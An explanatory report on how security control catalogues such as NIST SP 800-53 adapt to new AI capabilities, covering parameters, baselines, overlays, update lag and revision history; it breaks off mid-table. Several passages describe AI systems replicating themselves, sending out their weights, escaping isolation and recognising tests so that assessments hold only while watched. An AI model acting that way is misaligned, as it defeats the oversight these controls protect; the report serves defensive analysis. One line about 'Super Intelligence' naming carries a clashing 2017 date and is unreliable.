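# How control catalogues keep pace with new AI capabilities

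## Control catalogues and how a new capability becomes a control

A control catalogue is a published, numbered list of safeguards from which organisations select the ones their systems need. Each safeguard, called a control, is something an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check, such as limiting each account to the access it needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, publishes the best-known catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. US federal agencies have to use it, and NIST encourages other organisations to consider it.

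Organisations now use SP 800-53 and newer control catalogues written for AI to manage the risks of AI systems. The bodies that keep these catalogues revise them on schedules of weeks to years, while AI systems gain new abilities within months. Can a catalogue cover an ability that nobody had seen when it was written? Where it can't, which ways of updating it work better? Two good test cases are autonomous replication, where an AI system copies itself to new computers, and evaluation awareness, where a model can tell that it is being tested.

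### One control in detail

The current release of SP 800-53 has 1,014 active controls and control enhancements in 20 families, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use. Each family has a two-letter code. AC-6, for example, is the least privilege control in the access control family.

FedRAMP's *Access Control* reproduces the AC-6 control statement, a single sentence that allows users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their assigned tasks require. The sentence does not specify a technology or method. An AI agent that reads a worker's email through the worker's own login is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 applied to such agents before they went on sale.

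Ten enhancements follow the statement. An enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and an organisation that selects one must also implement the base control. AC-6(7) requires a periodic review of privileges, AC-6(8) stops listed software from running with higher privileges than the person running it, and AC-6(9) requires a log of each use of a privileged function.

Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls parameters. In AC-6(7), the blanks are the roles to review and how often to review them. An agency might write in "administrators" and "every three months", and those values then become part of the control that assessors check. Some blanks accept any value, while others are filled from a list of options. The options in AC-7, which covers failed logins, include locking the account, delaying the next attempt and notifying an administrator. Parameters are probably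 the part of any catalogue that can change fastest, because an organisation can add AI agents to its list of reviewed roles in an afternoon, without NIST publishing anything.

A body between NIST and the organisation, such as FedRAMP, can also fill in the blanks. FedRAMP's value for AC-6(8) is "any software except software explicitly documented". But under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP is removing most of the values it set.

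The procedure for assessing controls is in a companion volume, SP 800-53A. Assessors must determine whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome, according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016). To make that manageable, NIST divides each control into determination statements, small claims that an assessor can find true or false of a given system. AC-6(7) contains at least two: that someone reviewed the privileges on schedule, and that the organisation removed or reassigned those no longer needed. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* gives three methods for checking these claims: examine, interview and test. For AC-6(7), an assessor could read the records of the last review, ask an administrator how it went, and log in with an ordinary account to try an action that should fail.

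### Baselines, overlays and patches

NIST does not expect any organisation to implement all 1,014 entries. A baseline is the subset that a given class of system must implement, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out low, moderate and high baselines for security. The agency running a system separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. AC-6(8) is in none of the three, but FedRAMP includes it in its Class D baseline.

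Organisations then tailor the baseline by filling in parameters, dropping controls that don't apply, adding others and recording their reasons. This matters because NIST's stated assumptions for the baselines don't include insider threats, so an organisation that faces such threats probably needs further controls from the catalogue. An AI agent that holds valid credentials and exceeds its instructions looks much more like an insider than an outside attacker. Monitoring such an agent's account for atypical use seems an obvious precaution, but only the high baseline includes that control.

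An overlay does the same tailoring once for a whole community. It is a set of selections, changes and additions that fits an existing catalogue to one technology or use. Under NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay may start from a baseline or be written independently of one. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, covering generative and predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers (NIST, 2025). An overlay for agents could specify whose privileges to review and how often, without changing the text of AC-6.

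NIST can also update the catalogue itself without reissuing it, through a patch release that changes a few controls. On 27 August 2025, NIST issued Release 5.2.0, which added one control and two enhancements and revised an existing enhancement.

Some newer requirements are outcome statements, which name the result to achieve and leave the method open. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) links short statements of roughly this kind to related SP 800-53 controls. One calls for secure passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with a phishing-resistant second factor, but the provider chooses the product. Such statements differ from ordinary controls only in degree, since AC-6, for example, prescribes no method either.

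US federal documents since 29 September 2026 have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, and NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). In SP 800-53, however, SI is the code for the System and Information Integrity family, so SI-4 is not a control about AI.

### Four kinds of document

SP 800-53, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, MITRE's ATLAS and the safety policies of AI companies do different jobs, though people often discuss them as if they did the same one. An omission that is a gap in one may therefore not be a gap in another. One hazard that illustrates this is an AI agent with more access than its work requires.

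A control catalogue tells the organisation to limit the access, and an assessor can check whether it did.

A management framework describes how an organisation should run its risk work. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, groups that work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation following it would notice the agent's access, make someone responsible for it, estimate the risk and decide what to do. It could do all of that conscientiously and decide to accept the risk. A framework at this level of generality ages slowly, because it depends on few specific abilities or attacks, but for the same reason it gives an assessor little to test. (NIST's older Risk Management Framework, without the "AI", is something else again: the process through which federal agencies select, implement and assess SP 800-53 controls.)

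Lists of attacks or risks describe what can go wrong. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATT&CK, a list of techniques used by computer intruders, and ATLAS, a list of attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a volunteer-based software security foundation, publishes lists of leading risks. Its list for applications built on language models has an entry named "Excessive Agency" that fits the over-privileged agent well. Both organisations include advice on mitigation, which is partly why people mistake these lists for control catalogues. But a new entry doesn't oblige anyone to act until someone connects it to a control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* does this for ATT&CK by linking least privilege to many techniques, including creating accounts and manipulating access tokens.

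The fourth kind, the frontier safety framework, is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, were early examples. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which further safeguards become due. They address what a model could do if given access, and have little to do with how one customer sets an agent's permissions. A new ability can be enough to require further safeguards, even if no attack has taken place.

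Developers may support a decision under such a framework with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Because a safety case starts from one system, it can cover a hazard that no published list contains, provided the developer thinks of it.

### From demonstration to working control

Between a new capability and a control that does something about it lie seven stages.

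1. Demonstration. Someone shows, in a laboratory or through an incident, that an AI system can do the thing.
2. Recognition. The people who keep the catalogue accept that it is a hazard they should address. Nothing forces them to decide by a given date.
3. Drafting. Someone writes a control statement. Members of the public can do this too: NIST's *User Guide* describes an online form for proposing a new control, with boxes for the statement and for a discussion of it.
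4. Publication. The catalogue's keepers consult on the text and issue it.
5. Adoption. A baseline, an overlay or a contract makes the control binding on somebody. Until then it is only available, like AC-6(8) for an agency that follows NIST's baselines as they stand.
6. Implementation. Organisations buy, configure and train.
7. Assessment. Someone checks that the control works.

Some of the delay is deliberate. NIST puts proposed changes through public review to build consensus and keep the catalogue stable, and an organisation that has spent a year adapting its systems to the catalogue has good reason to want it unchanged. This process can take years. The first draft of Revision 5 is dated February 2016 and the final text September 2020 (NIST, 2020).

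The last stage can also be delayed by unfinished documents. NIST (2022) finalised the matching assessment procedures in January 2022, sixteen months after the controls. Until then, assessors had no final official procedures for checking the new controls. NIST has since developed an online comment tool so that it can release controls and procedures together, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases automation-friendly security and privacy assessment procedures*.

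Real cases need not follow this order. A company can install a safeguard the day after it sees a demonstration, years before any catalogue contains it. The speed of catalogue updates therefore matters most for organisations that do little more than the catalogue requires, and for the regulators and customers who rely on it to know what those organisations have done.

### Update lag, coverage and anticipation

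Update lag, one of three measures for comparing catalogues, is the time between the first good evidence of a hazard and a control against it coming into force. A control comes into force at the fifth stage, when it binds somebody. Publication dates are much easier to find, but they tend to understate the lag. The starting date is also uncertain, because reasonable people disagree about when the evidence became good.

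Coverage is the share of a stated set of hazards that at least one control in the catalogue addresses. Anticipation is the share addressed by a control written before anyone had demonstrated the hazard. If a researcher lists twenty hazards and finds controls for twelve, coverage is 60%. If five of those twelve had a control before they were first demonstrated, anticipation is 25%.

Both figures depend heavily on who drew up the list and on what counts as "addresses". Least privilege makes it harder for an intruder to create accounts, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping states, because an ordinary account can't create others. But it doesn't stop an agent whose assigned job is to create accounts. NIST warns users not to assume that its own mappings between SP 800-53 and other frameworks show equivalence, because the analysis behind them can be subjective. Counting controls is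 also limited as a measure because, as NIST notes in its guidance on baselines, protection seldom comes from one control alone, and a single control can fail without the organisation losing the protection it needs. A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is still useful to know when a hazard has no control at all.

### Two test cases

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep itself running without human help. The system needs its own weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model), a machine elsewhere to run them on, and money or stolen credentials to keep that machine going. Existing controls already apply to each of these needs. For example, AC-6 limits who and what can read the weights, and AC-4, on information flow, governs what may leave the network. A catalogue might therefore cover replication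 without naming it. Replication also leaves traces, such as network traffic, new accounts and bills, so an assessor can check the barriers against it without relying on the model's good behaviour.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It harms nobody by itself. NIST defines security controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information, and a model that distinguishes a test from real use damages none of these. But this ability can make test results less reliable as evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software switched to cleaner settings during the test, so their certificates were poor evidence of emissions on the road.

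How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the control. The evidence for AC-6 is mostly permission settings, which stay the same whether or not the model detects a test. But to assess a control that requires an agent to refuse instructions from outside its task, the assessor has to run the agent and watch it, and the result may hold only while someone is watching. A catalogue's keepers can respond to replication by adding or strengthening a barrier. Evaluation awareness, however, weakens the assessment of existing controls that depend on the model's behaviour, and would do the same to any new ones.

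## Theory: what a fixed list can and cannot anticipate

### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the legislatures, regulators and courts that oversee it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. As a result, some rules stay in force long after the technology they describe has gone, and some new technologies have no rules at all. Writing the rules earlier doesn't easily solve this, because nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on. By the time the effects are plain, changing the technology has become expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) applies it to AI.

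Control catalogues have a pacing problem too, though probably a milder one. NIST can change SP 800-53 without a vote in Congress, and a text that is slow to change does harm only if it depends on something that changes fast. English theft law covered stolen cars without amendment, because it hardly mattered what the thief took. But it didn't cover joyriders, who meant to abandon the car rather than keep it, so Parliament had to create a separate offence in 1930. The question about a new AI ability is therefore whether it breaks an assumption on which the existing controls depend.

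### How many safeguards a list needs

The best-known argument that a short list can't cope with many dangers is the law of requisite variety. It comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things.

Ashby starts with a two-player game on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The other player sees the choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. A responder who wants the same outcome every time must therefore use a different column for each row, and three columns can cover only three rows. Against nine disturbances, three responses leave at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, so the responder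 will sometimes lose if only one outcome is acceptable.

In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby also writes this with logarithms, as V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>, where the terms measure the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses. This suggests that control catalogues fall further behind, because AI systems keep adding disturbances while the catalogues' keepers add responses every few years.

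But the result depends heavily on the condition about columns. Ashby relaxes it a few pages later, letting each outcome appear k times in a column, so that one response can turn k different disturbances into the same outcome. The minimum then falls to r/(kc). If k is 3, three responses can hold nine disturbances to a single outcome. Ashby's example is a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blows and bites mostly harmless. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to meet each thrust with the right parry. A catalogue needs constant additions if each control counters only one specific threat, but may not if each control handles many.

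Later writers have made similar objections. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point to a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poison in a fairly complex environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology". Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only the ways a table can be arranged. The law can't show that catalogues must fail, because that depends on how large k is for real controls.

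Ashby's account of the thermostat is more worrying for catalogues that change only after incidents. When someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the thermostat reacts only once the temperature has begun to fall, so it can never regulate perfectly. That is good enough when small errors come before large ones and give warning of them. If an AI system copies itself to one forgotten server and staff find the copy the next day, the catalogue's keepers can learn from the incident. The lesson is much less useful if nobody notices until there are ten thousand copies.

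### What a general control can stop

An AI agent with read-only access to one folder of invoices can't delete the company's backups, even if an outsider has hidden instructions in an invoice, the software has a bug, or the agent has come up with a plan that nobody at the company would have thought of. Network isolation works the same way. A computer with no route to the internet can't send a model's weights to a server abroad, whoever or whatever is trying to send them.

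Writing a control that restricts harmful actions requires knowing which actions could do damage, but not who will attempt them, why, or by what trick. This is why a fixed list can anticipate new capabilities at all. It is a much stronger answer to the pacing problem than a promise to revise faster, because a control that already works doesn't have to wait for an update.

A general control can protect against AI abilities that nobody foresaw, but some new abilities can defeat it. An agent that may only send text to its user could still do harm if it is persuasive enough to talk the user into running a command. Isolation depends on software that has flaws, and an agent that is good at finding flaws may find them. Least privilege also limits an agent less as its job grows, because an agent that runs a company's servers needs nearly full access, while one that sorts invoices needs very little.

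### The price of generality

General controls are vague, so people argue about what they require. Say a coding agent has to install software packages. Its developers think the task requires internet access, and an assessor thinks an internal copy of the packages would be enough. Both positions fit AC-6, the least privilege control. The developers also know better than the assessor how much a tighter limit would hinder their work, so they can exaggerate the effect.

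Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, judges whether such arguments are worth settling in advance by the expense and effort involved. A rule's content is set before people act (a speed limit of 55 miles an hour), while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or an assessor applies it (drive at a reasonable speed). Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because everyone subject to one, and whoever judges them, must work out what it means. Rules are also easier to learn, so people are more likely to follow them.

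Detailed controls are more useful for situations that many organisations face. If it takes two weeks to work out the right permissions for an email agent, the keepers of a catalogue can do the work once, while 500 organisations working separately would spend 1,000 weeks on it. But this saving depends on the permissions remaining suitable. If email agents change so much in six months that the permissions no longer make sense, the organisations must do the work anyway, and those that follow the old rule may be less safe than if they had worked out their own permissions.

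Kaplow also distinguishes when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is, two things people often confuse. "No agent may use the network" is a very simple rule, while a standard can run to pages of factors for an assessor to weigh. So a catalogue's keepers can't make a control more adaptable just by shortening it, or more certain just by adding text. But they can combine rules and standards. AC-6 is close to a standard, and an organisation that fills in the parameters of its enhancements turns parts of it into rules.

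### Deciding what the text leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a revised Nobel lecture, gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and the contract can't list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it.

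Hart mainly studies who has the right to decide whatever the contract omits. If the plant had bought the mine, it could require the cleaner coal. A longer contract doesn't necessarily help. US contracts with private prisons cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but Hart and two co-authors argued in 1997 that the contracts left large gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor could therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards.

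An organisation that follows a control catalogue is often in the mine's position, because it has to decide what to do about any new AI ability the catalogue does not cover and pay for any extra safeguard. One remedy that needs no forecast is a control that names a person with the authority to suspend an agent when it shows an ability outside its approved description. Hart's analysis suggests a drawback here too. The mine's manager has less reason to develop better methods if the plant can veto them, and a company may put less effort into new safeguards if an outside assessor has to approve each one.

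Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, dispute that unforeseeable events are such an obstacle. The parties may be unable to describe what will happen, but if they can forecast how well off they might be, and with what probability, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later. An outcome statement such as "No copy of the model runs on a computer outside the company's control" works on much the same principle, because it doesn't require a list of the ways a model might get out.

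Getting people to fill in the details honestly is difficult. Hart describes the kind of procedure Maskin and Tirole have in mind. Suppose the mine's manager says that clean coal costs her $50 a ton to produce, and the plant thinks the figure is $40. The plant can challenge her. She then pays a large fine to a third party and chooses whether to sell at $45. If she sells, she reveals that her cost is below $50, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant must also pay a fine. Knowing this, she should tell the truth at the start.

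Eighteen years after the paper appeared, Hart knew of no real contract that used such a procedure, and he concluded that the people who write contracts are not fully rational. Hart and Moore's earlier reply, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), kept the assumption of rationality and built a model in which contracts are still incomplete, but Hart came to think the model's assumptions were too strong. Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) adds that the theorem shows only that the parties lose nothing by being unable to describe events. Their contract may still fall short of an ideal one for other reasons.

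For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that both parties learn afterwards which state of the world occurred. This is reasonable for coal and fairly reasonable for replication, which leaves traces. It is much less reasonable for a model that can recognise a test, because the company and the assessor may never find out whether the model meets an outcome statement in ordinary use.

### A model of uncovered hazards

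The keepers of a catalogue can revise it more often or write controls that are more general. A simple model allows a rough comparison.

Suppose λ new hazards appear each year, and existing general controls cover a share g of them. The remaining λ(1 − g) a year need new controls. The catalogue's maintainers take R years to recognise a hazard and publish a revision every T years. If recognition is equally likely at any point in that cycle, the average wait for the next revision is T/2. Adoption takes another D years, so the mean update lag is R + T/2 + D.

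Little's law, from the theory of queues, turns this into a number of hazards. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. A shop that gets 30 customers an hour, each staying ten minutes, has five customers in it on average. So the average number of hazards without a control is

λ(1 − g)(R + T/2 + D).

As an illustration with invented values, let λ = 6, g = 0.7, R = 1, T = 7 and D = 3. The general controls then miss 1.8 hazards each year. These remain uncovered for an average of 7.5 years, so on average 13.5 hazards are uncovered at any time.

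| Change to the starting case | Mean wait (years) | Hazards uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Adoption takes one year instead of three | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Revisions every quarter | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| General controls reach 90% instead of 70% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Quarterly revisions and 90% reach | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Quarterly revision nearly halves the total, but revising more often would barely reduce it further. Even with continuous revision the total would be 7.2, because recognition and adoption together take four years. Frequent revisions might also slow adoption if organisations can't keep up. If the adoption time, D, rose from 3 years to about 6.4, the whole gain would disappear.

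Raising g does better in this example, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. Going from 70% to 90% means covering two-thirds of the hazards that general controls currently miss, and the model doesn't account for how hard that would be. It may be impossible for some kinds of hazard. The result is also very sensitive to g, which is difficult to measure. If g is actually 0.6, the starting figure is 18 rather than 13.5.

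The model treats all hazards as equal, but four severe ones could easily be worse than thirteen minor ones. It also assumes that hazards arrive at a steady rate. If λ doubled to 12 and stayed there, the number uncovered would climb to 27 over the following eleven years. New AI abilities may also resemble the hazards that general controls were written for less and less, which would lower g even if the catalogue didn't change.

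The count is probably also too optimistic because it measures only adoption, and an adopted control may still not work. When a general control fails, it exposes organisations to many hazards at once, and extra layers help only if the same event doesn't defeat them all. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the accident disabled three of them.

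### How the arrangement of a catalogue hides gaps

To raise g, a catalogue's maintainers have to notice what their general controls miss. Whether they do depends partly on how they arrange the list. Ee and colleagues compared three arrangements from cybersecurity at a time when they could find no equivalent of SP 800-53 for AI.

A functional catalogue groups controls by the job they do, such as managing access or responding to incidents. The 20 families of SP 800-53 mostly follow this pattern. Ee and colleagues considered this the best arrangement for protecting against unknown threats, because the jobs stay much the same while the technology changes. A missing job is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell whether the controls together would stop a particular attack.

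A lifecycle catalogue groups safeguards by stage, from design through training and release to daily use. This shows whether safeguards begin too late, for example if nearly all of them apply after release. The catalogue can omit work that doesn't belong to a single stage, such as guarding against insiders.

A threat-based catalogue lists the techniques attackers use and the defences against each. Its maintainers can check coverage one technique at a time, but they will tend to miss risks that involve no attacker.

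Ee and colleagues tested the first two arrangements on the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found significant gaps in governance, in pre-release reviews that depend on risk assessment results, and in monitoring and incident response after release. They recommended starting with functions, where the existing material was most detailed, and developing the other two arrangements alongside.

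How a catalogue is arranged affects both test cases. In a functional catalogue, the controls relevant to autonomous replication are spread across access, networks and monitoring, and every family can look complete without anyone asking whether together they would stop a model from copying itself. Reviewers using a threat-based list would ask that question directly, but only if the list's keepers count the AI system itself as a possible attacker. Evaluation awareness is likely to be missing from a threat-based list, because a model that notices it is being tested hasn't attacked anything. It is easier to see in a lifecycle catalogue, where testing before release is a separate stage and someone has to judge how reliable the results are.

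## Revision histories of general security catalogues, 2005 to 2026

NIST issued the first version of SP 800-53 in February 2005 and has since published five full revisions and two patch releases. Over that time the catalogue has had to cover technologies that barely existed when it first appeared, including commercial cloud computing and the modern smartphone. Its revision history is the clearest record of how a large control catalogue changes, because NIST dated its drafts and usually gave reasons for its changes.

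### Eight versions in twenty years

A 2002 law on federal information security led NIST to write the catalogue. NIST published the first draft in November 2003, according to Route Fifty's *NIST issues final draft of IT security controls* (2005), and the final text fifteen months later, after working through more than 1,200 comments.

| Version | Date | Months since last version | Controls and enhancements | Main additions | Reason NIST gave |
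|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First issue | Feb 2005 | – | about 300 | 17 families | The 2002 law |
| Revision 1 | Dec 2006 | 22 | no figure | Material on portable devices and outside service providers | Clearer text, less repetition |
| Revision 2 | Dec 2007 | 12 | about 350 | Appendix on industrial control systems | Urgent need for guidance on these systems |
| Revision 3 | Aug 2009 | 20 | about 650 | Program Management family | One catalogue for national security and other systems |
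| Revision 4 | Apr 2013 | 44 | about 965 | Eight privacy families, overlays | More sophisticated and frequent attacks |
| Revision 5 | Sep 2020 | 89 | 1,007 active | Families for personal information and supply chains | One catalogue for all kinds of organisation |
| Release 5.1.1 | Nov 2023 | 38 | 1,011 active | One control, three enhancements | Recent weaknesses in identity systems |
| Release 5.2.0 | Aug 2025 | 21 | 1,014 active | One control, two enhancements | An executive order on cybersecurity |

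The counts up to 2013 are approximate and come from *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* (2026), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells compliance software. The later counts are calculated from the 1,014 active entries in FedRAMP's reference by subtracting those that each patch release added.

NIST (2006) planned to review the catalogue every two years, but kept to that schedule for about one cycle. Revision 3 came eight months after its scheduled date, Revision 4 took nearly four years, and Revision 5 took more than seven. The catalogue tripled in size between 2005 and 2013, and from Revision 3 onwards NIST shared the drafting with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Either change could have slowed the work.

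Some of the delay came from NIST's preference for public review and a stable text. NIST's *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Revision 3, 2009) deferred some "thoughtful and insightful" suggestions to the next major revision in a postscript. People who made those suggestions in mid-2009 had to wait until April 2013 for that revision.

Cloud computing shows how long recognition can take. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, and the US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 to authorise cloud services. In 2013, NIST presented cloud and mobile computing as areas that Revision 4 addressed. Agencies that moved to the cloud before then had some relevant controls, because Revision 1 had already expanded the material on outside service providers, which include cloud companies. An assessor in 2010 could have applied those controls to a rented server,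 but with little detailed guidance.

Revision 5 is still a list of safeguards rather than results, although NIST describes it as more "outcome-based". NIST's *Summary of Significant Changes* illustrates the change with AC-3, the control on enforcing access decisions. The old text began "The information system enforces approved authorizations", and the new one begins "Enforce approved authorizations". NIST notes that the technical content stayed the same. Dropping the subject leaves open whether a person, a program or a supplier does the enforcing, which probably helps a control outlast a particular technology.

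### How often NIST retires a control

SaltyCloud puts the total at 1,196 entries, 182 more than FedRAMP, which leaves out withdrawn controls. SaltyCloud apparently includes them, an easy mistake to make because NIST keeps their numbers in its tables, presumably so that old references still make sense.

If that explanation is right, NIST has withdrawn about 15% of the entries it ever put in the catalogue. The two patch releases only added entries, so all 182 withdrawals happened by 2020, at an average of twelve a year, or roughly 2% of the catalogue.

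Even 2% overstates how much NIST discards, because a withdrawn control's entry usually names another control that absorbed it. Revision 5, for example, withdrew SA-12, a single control on supply chain protection, and moved its ideas into a new family that now has 27 entries. NIST seems very rarely to delete a safeguard because nobody needs it any more.

The published figures don't add up, which makes it hard to give a more precise rate for each revision. IANS Research's *How to Transition from NIST SP 800-53 Rev. 4 to Rev. 5* (2021) counts 269 additions in Revision 5. Adding those to SaltyCloud's 965 gives 1,234, but the total including withdrawn entries should have been about 1,189 in 2020. One possible cause is that the privacy controls moved from an appendix into the main catalogue, so one person might count them as old and another as new.

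The low retirement rate fits the argument that general controls last. Least privilege, for example, was in the 2005 catalogue and applies to AI agents now. But controls may also stay because nobody gains much by removing them. Keeping an unused entry takes NIST almost no work, and organisations can ignore it if it isn't in their baseline. Telling these explanations apart would take data on which controls organisations still select and what happens when they drop one.

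### Three weeks or three years

Revision 5 of NIST SP 800-53 took about three years to go from its first full public draft, in August 2017, to the final text, in September 2020. The February 2016 entry in NIST's document history was a call for comments before drafting began. Release 5.1.1 took three weeks in 2023. NIST opened comments on 17 October, closed them on 31 October and issued the release on 7 November (NIST, 2023).

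NIST allowed two weeks for comments instead of its usual 30, 60 or 90 days. Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who manages the group responsible, told Federal News Network that the severity of the problem justified hurrying. NIST proposed two enhancements and published three, so comments may still have changed the text.

Release 5.2.0 followed Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed on 6 June 2025 and which gave NIST until 2 September to add guidance on deploying software updates safely. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016) records a draft on 22 July and a final release on 27 August, 82 days after the order.

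NIST had also issued a quick update in 2007, when it decided that operators of federal industrial control systems, such as those that run dams and power stations, couldn't wait for the regular revision. NIST's *News & Events* (2007) lists the draft on 16 November and the announcement of Revision 2 on 27 December, less than six weeks later.

Patch releases are fast mainly because they are small. Revision 5 took 37 months and had 269 additions by IANS Research's count, or about seven a month. Release 5.1.1 had four additions in three weeks, or about six a month, and Release 5.2.0 had fewer than three a month. These figures exclude the drafting that NIST did before opening comments. So the advantage of patch releases is that an urgent control doesn't have to wait for 268 others. If a catalogue has to add hundreds of new AI controls, patch releases might not be much quicker than a full revision.

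### IA-13 and the wait after publication

Release 5.1.1 centres on control IA-13, which covers identity providers. An identity provider checks a person's login and issues a token, a signed file that other services accept as proof of who the person is. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens and read other people's email without knowing their passwords. In 2023, intruders used a key stolen from Microsoft to do this to US officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST.

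IA-13 requires organisations to use identity providers and authorisation servers to manage the identities and access rights of users, devices and "non-person entities". Its enhancements cover protecting signing keys and checking tokens. NIST wrote the control because of an email breach, but "non-person entities" is a broad term, so it also covers AI agents that have their own accounts.

But hardly anybody has to implement it. CSF Tools' *IA-13* shows that the control is not in NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the privacy baseline, or any of the three baselines for industrial systems. Pillitteri said, "So we're not saying you have to do it ..." Organisations already using Revision 5 may also put off the changes until Release 6.0.0, which NIST has yet to issue.

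Although publication took three weeks, adoption has no end date. In the previous section's model of uncovered hazards, faster drafting shortens one part of the wait, but the wait never ends for an organisation that implements only its baseline. Release 5.2.0 didn't change the baselines either.

NIST can change a baseline quickly when someone with authority has already decided the matter. In November 2007 it announced that CP-4, which requires tests of contingency plans, would join the low baseline. The White House budget office had already told agencies to test their plans for every system. The change took effect with Revision 2 the following month.

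FedRAMP shows how long adoption takes when hundreds of controls change at once. NIST published Revision 5 in September 2020. FedRAMP published draft baselines based on it in December 2021, according to Wilson Consulting Group's *FedRAMP Has New Baseline Security Control Requirements* (2024). FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023) announced the final baselines at the end of May 2023, 32 months after NIST published Revision 5.

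Cloud companies then needed time to comply. FedRAMP's transition plan (2023) gave those with an existing authorisation until September 2023 to work out how their systems differed from the new requirements. A company that had its last annual assessment in early July 2023 got up to a year from that date to implement and test the changes. It could therefore start using a control as late as July 2024, nearly four years after NIST finalised it in September 2020.

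Federal agencies were supposed to update their own systems faster, and NIST withdrew Revision 4 a year after publishing its successor. The update lag for one control can therefore differ by almost three years depending on whose systems it protects. FedRAMP has since started a different authorisation route, called 20x, partly to reduce such delays.

### Revision and transition at ISO and PCI

Two other widely used catalogues have gone through major revisions. ISO/IEC 27002 is an international list of information security controls. Companies mostly use it alongside ISO/IEC 27001, the standard auditors certify them against. PCI DSS is a set of requirements for businesses that handle payment cards, and the card companies enforce it by contract.

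| | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27002 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Revision 4 to 5 | 2013 to 2022 | 3.2.1 to 4.0 |
| Interval | 7 years 5 months | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Additions | 269 controls and enhancements | 11 controls | 64 requirements |
| Transition | One year for agencies, nearly four for some cloud companies | Three years from the matching edition of ISO/IEC 27001 | Two years, or three for most new requirements |

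ISO's revision reduced the number of controls from 114 to 93, almost entirely through mergers. One of the eleven new controls covers the use of cloud services, which ISO added nine years after NIST did. ISO had published separate cloud guidance in 2015, so organisations that knew about it didn't have to wait for the main list.

The PCI council's treatment of new requirements is the most useful contrast with IA-13. Of the 64 new requirements in version 4.0, 13 applied immediately to anyone assessed against it, and the other 51 counted as good practice until they became compulsory on 31 March 2025. A shop's managers could read the text in 2022, see when it would bind them, and plan their spending. NIST could presumably do something similar by publishing a control with the date on which it will join a baseline.

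Each of the three transitions took at least a year. Companies have to buy software, change contracts and retrain staff, however quickly the catalogue is written.

### Controls before and after the incident

The table below is a rough test of whether SP 800-53 anticipated hazards. For three hazards that have had a specific control since 2020, it compares the date of the best-known incident with the dates of that control and of an older, more general one.

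| Hazard | General control, in Revision 4 (2013) | Incident | Specific control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering by way of a supplier | SA-12, supply chain protection | SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Supply chain family, September 2020 |
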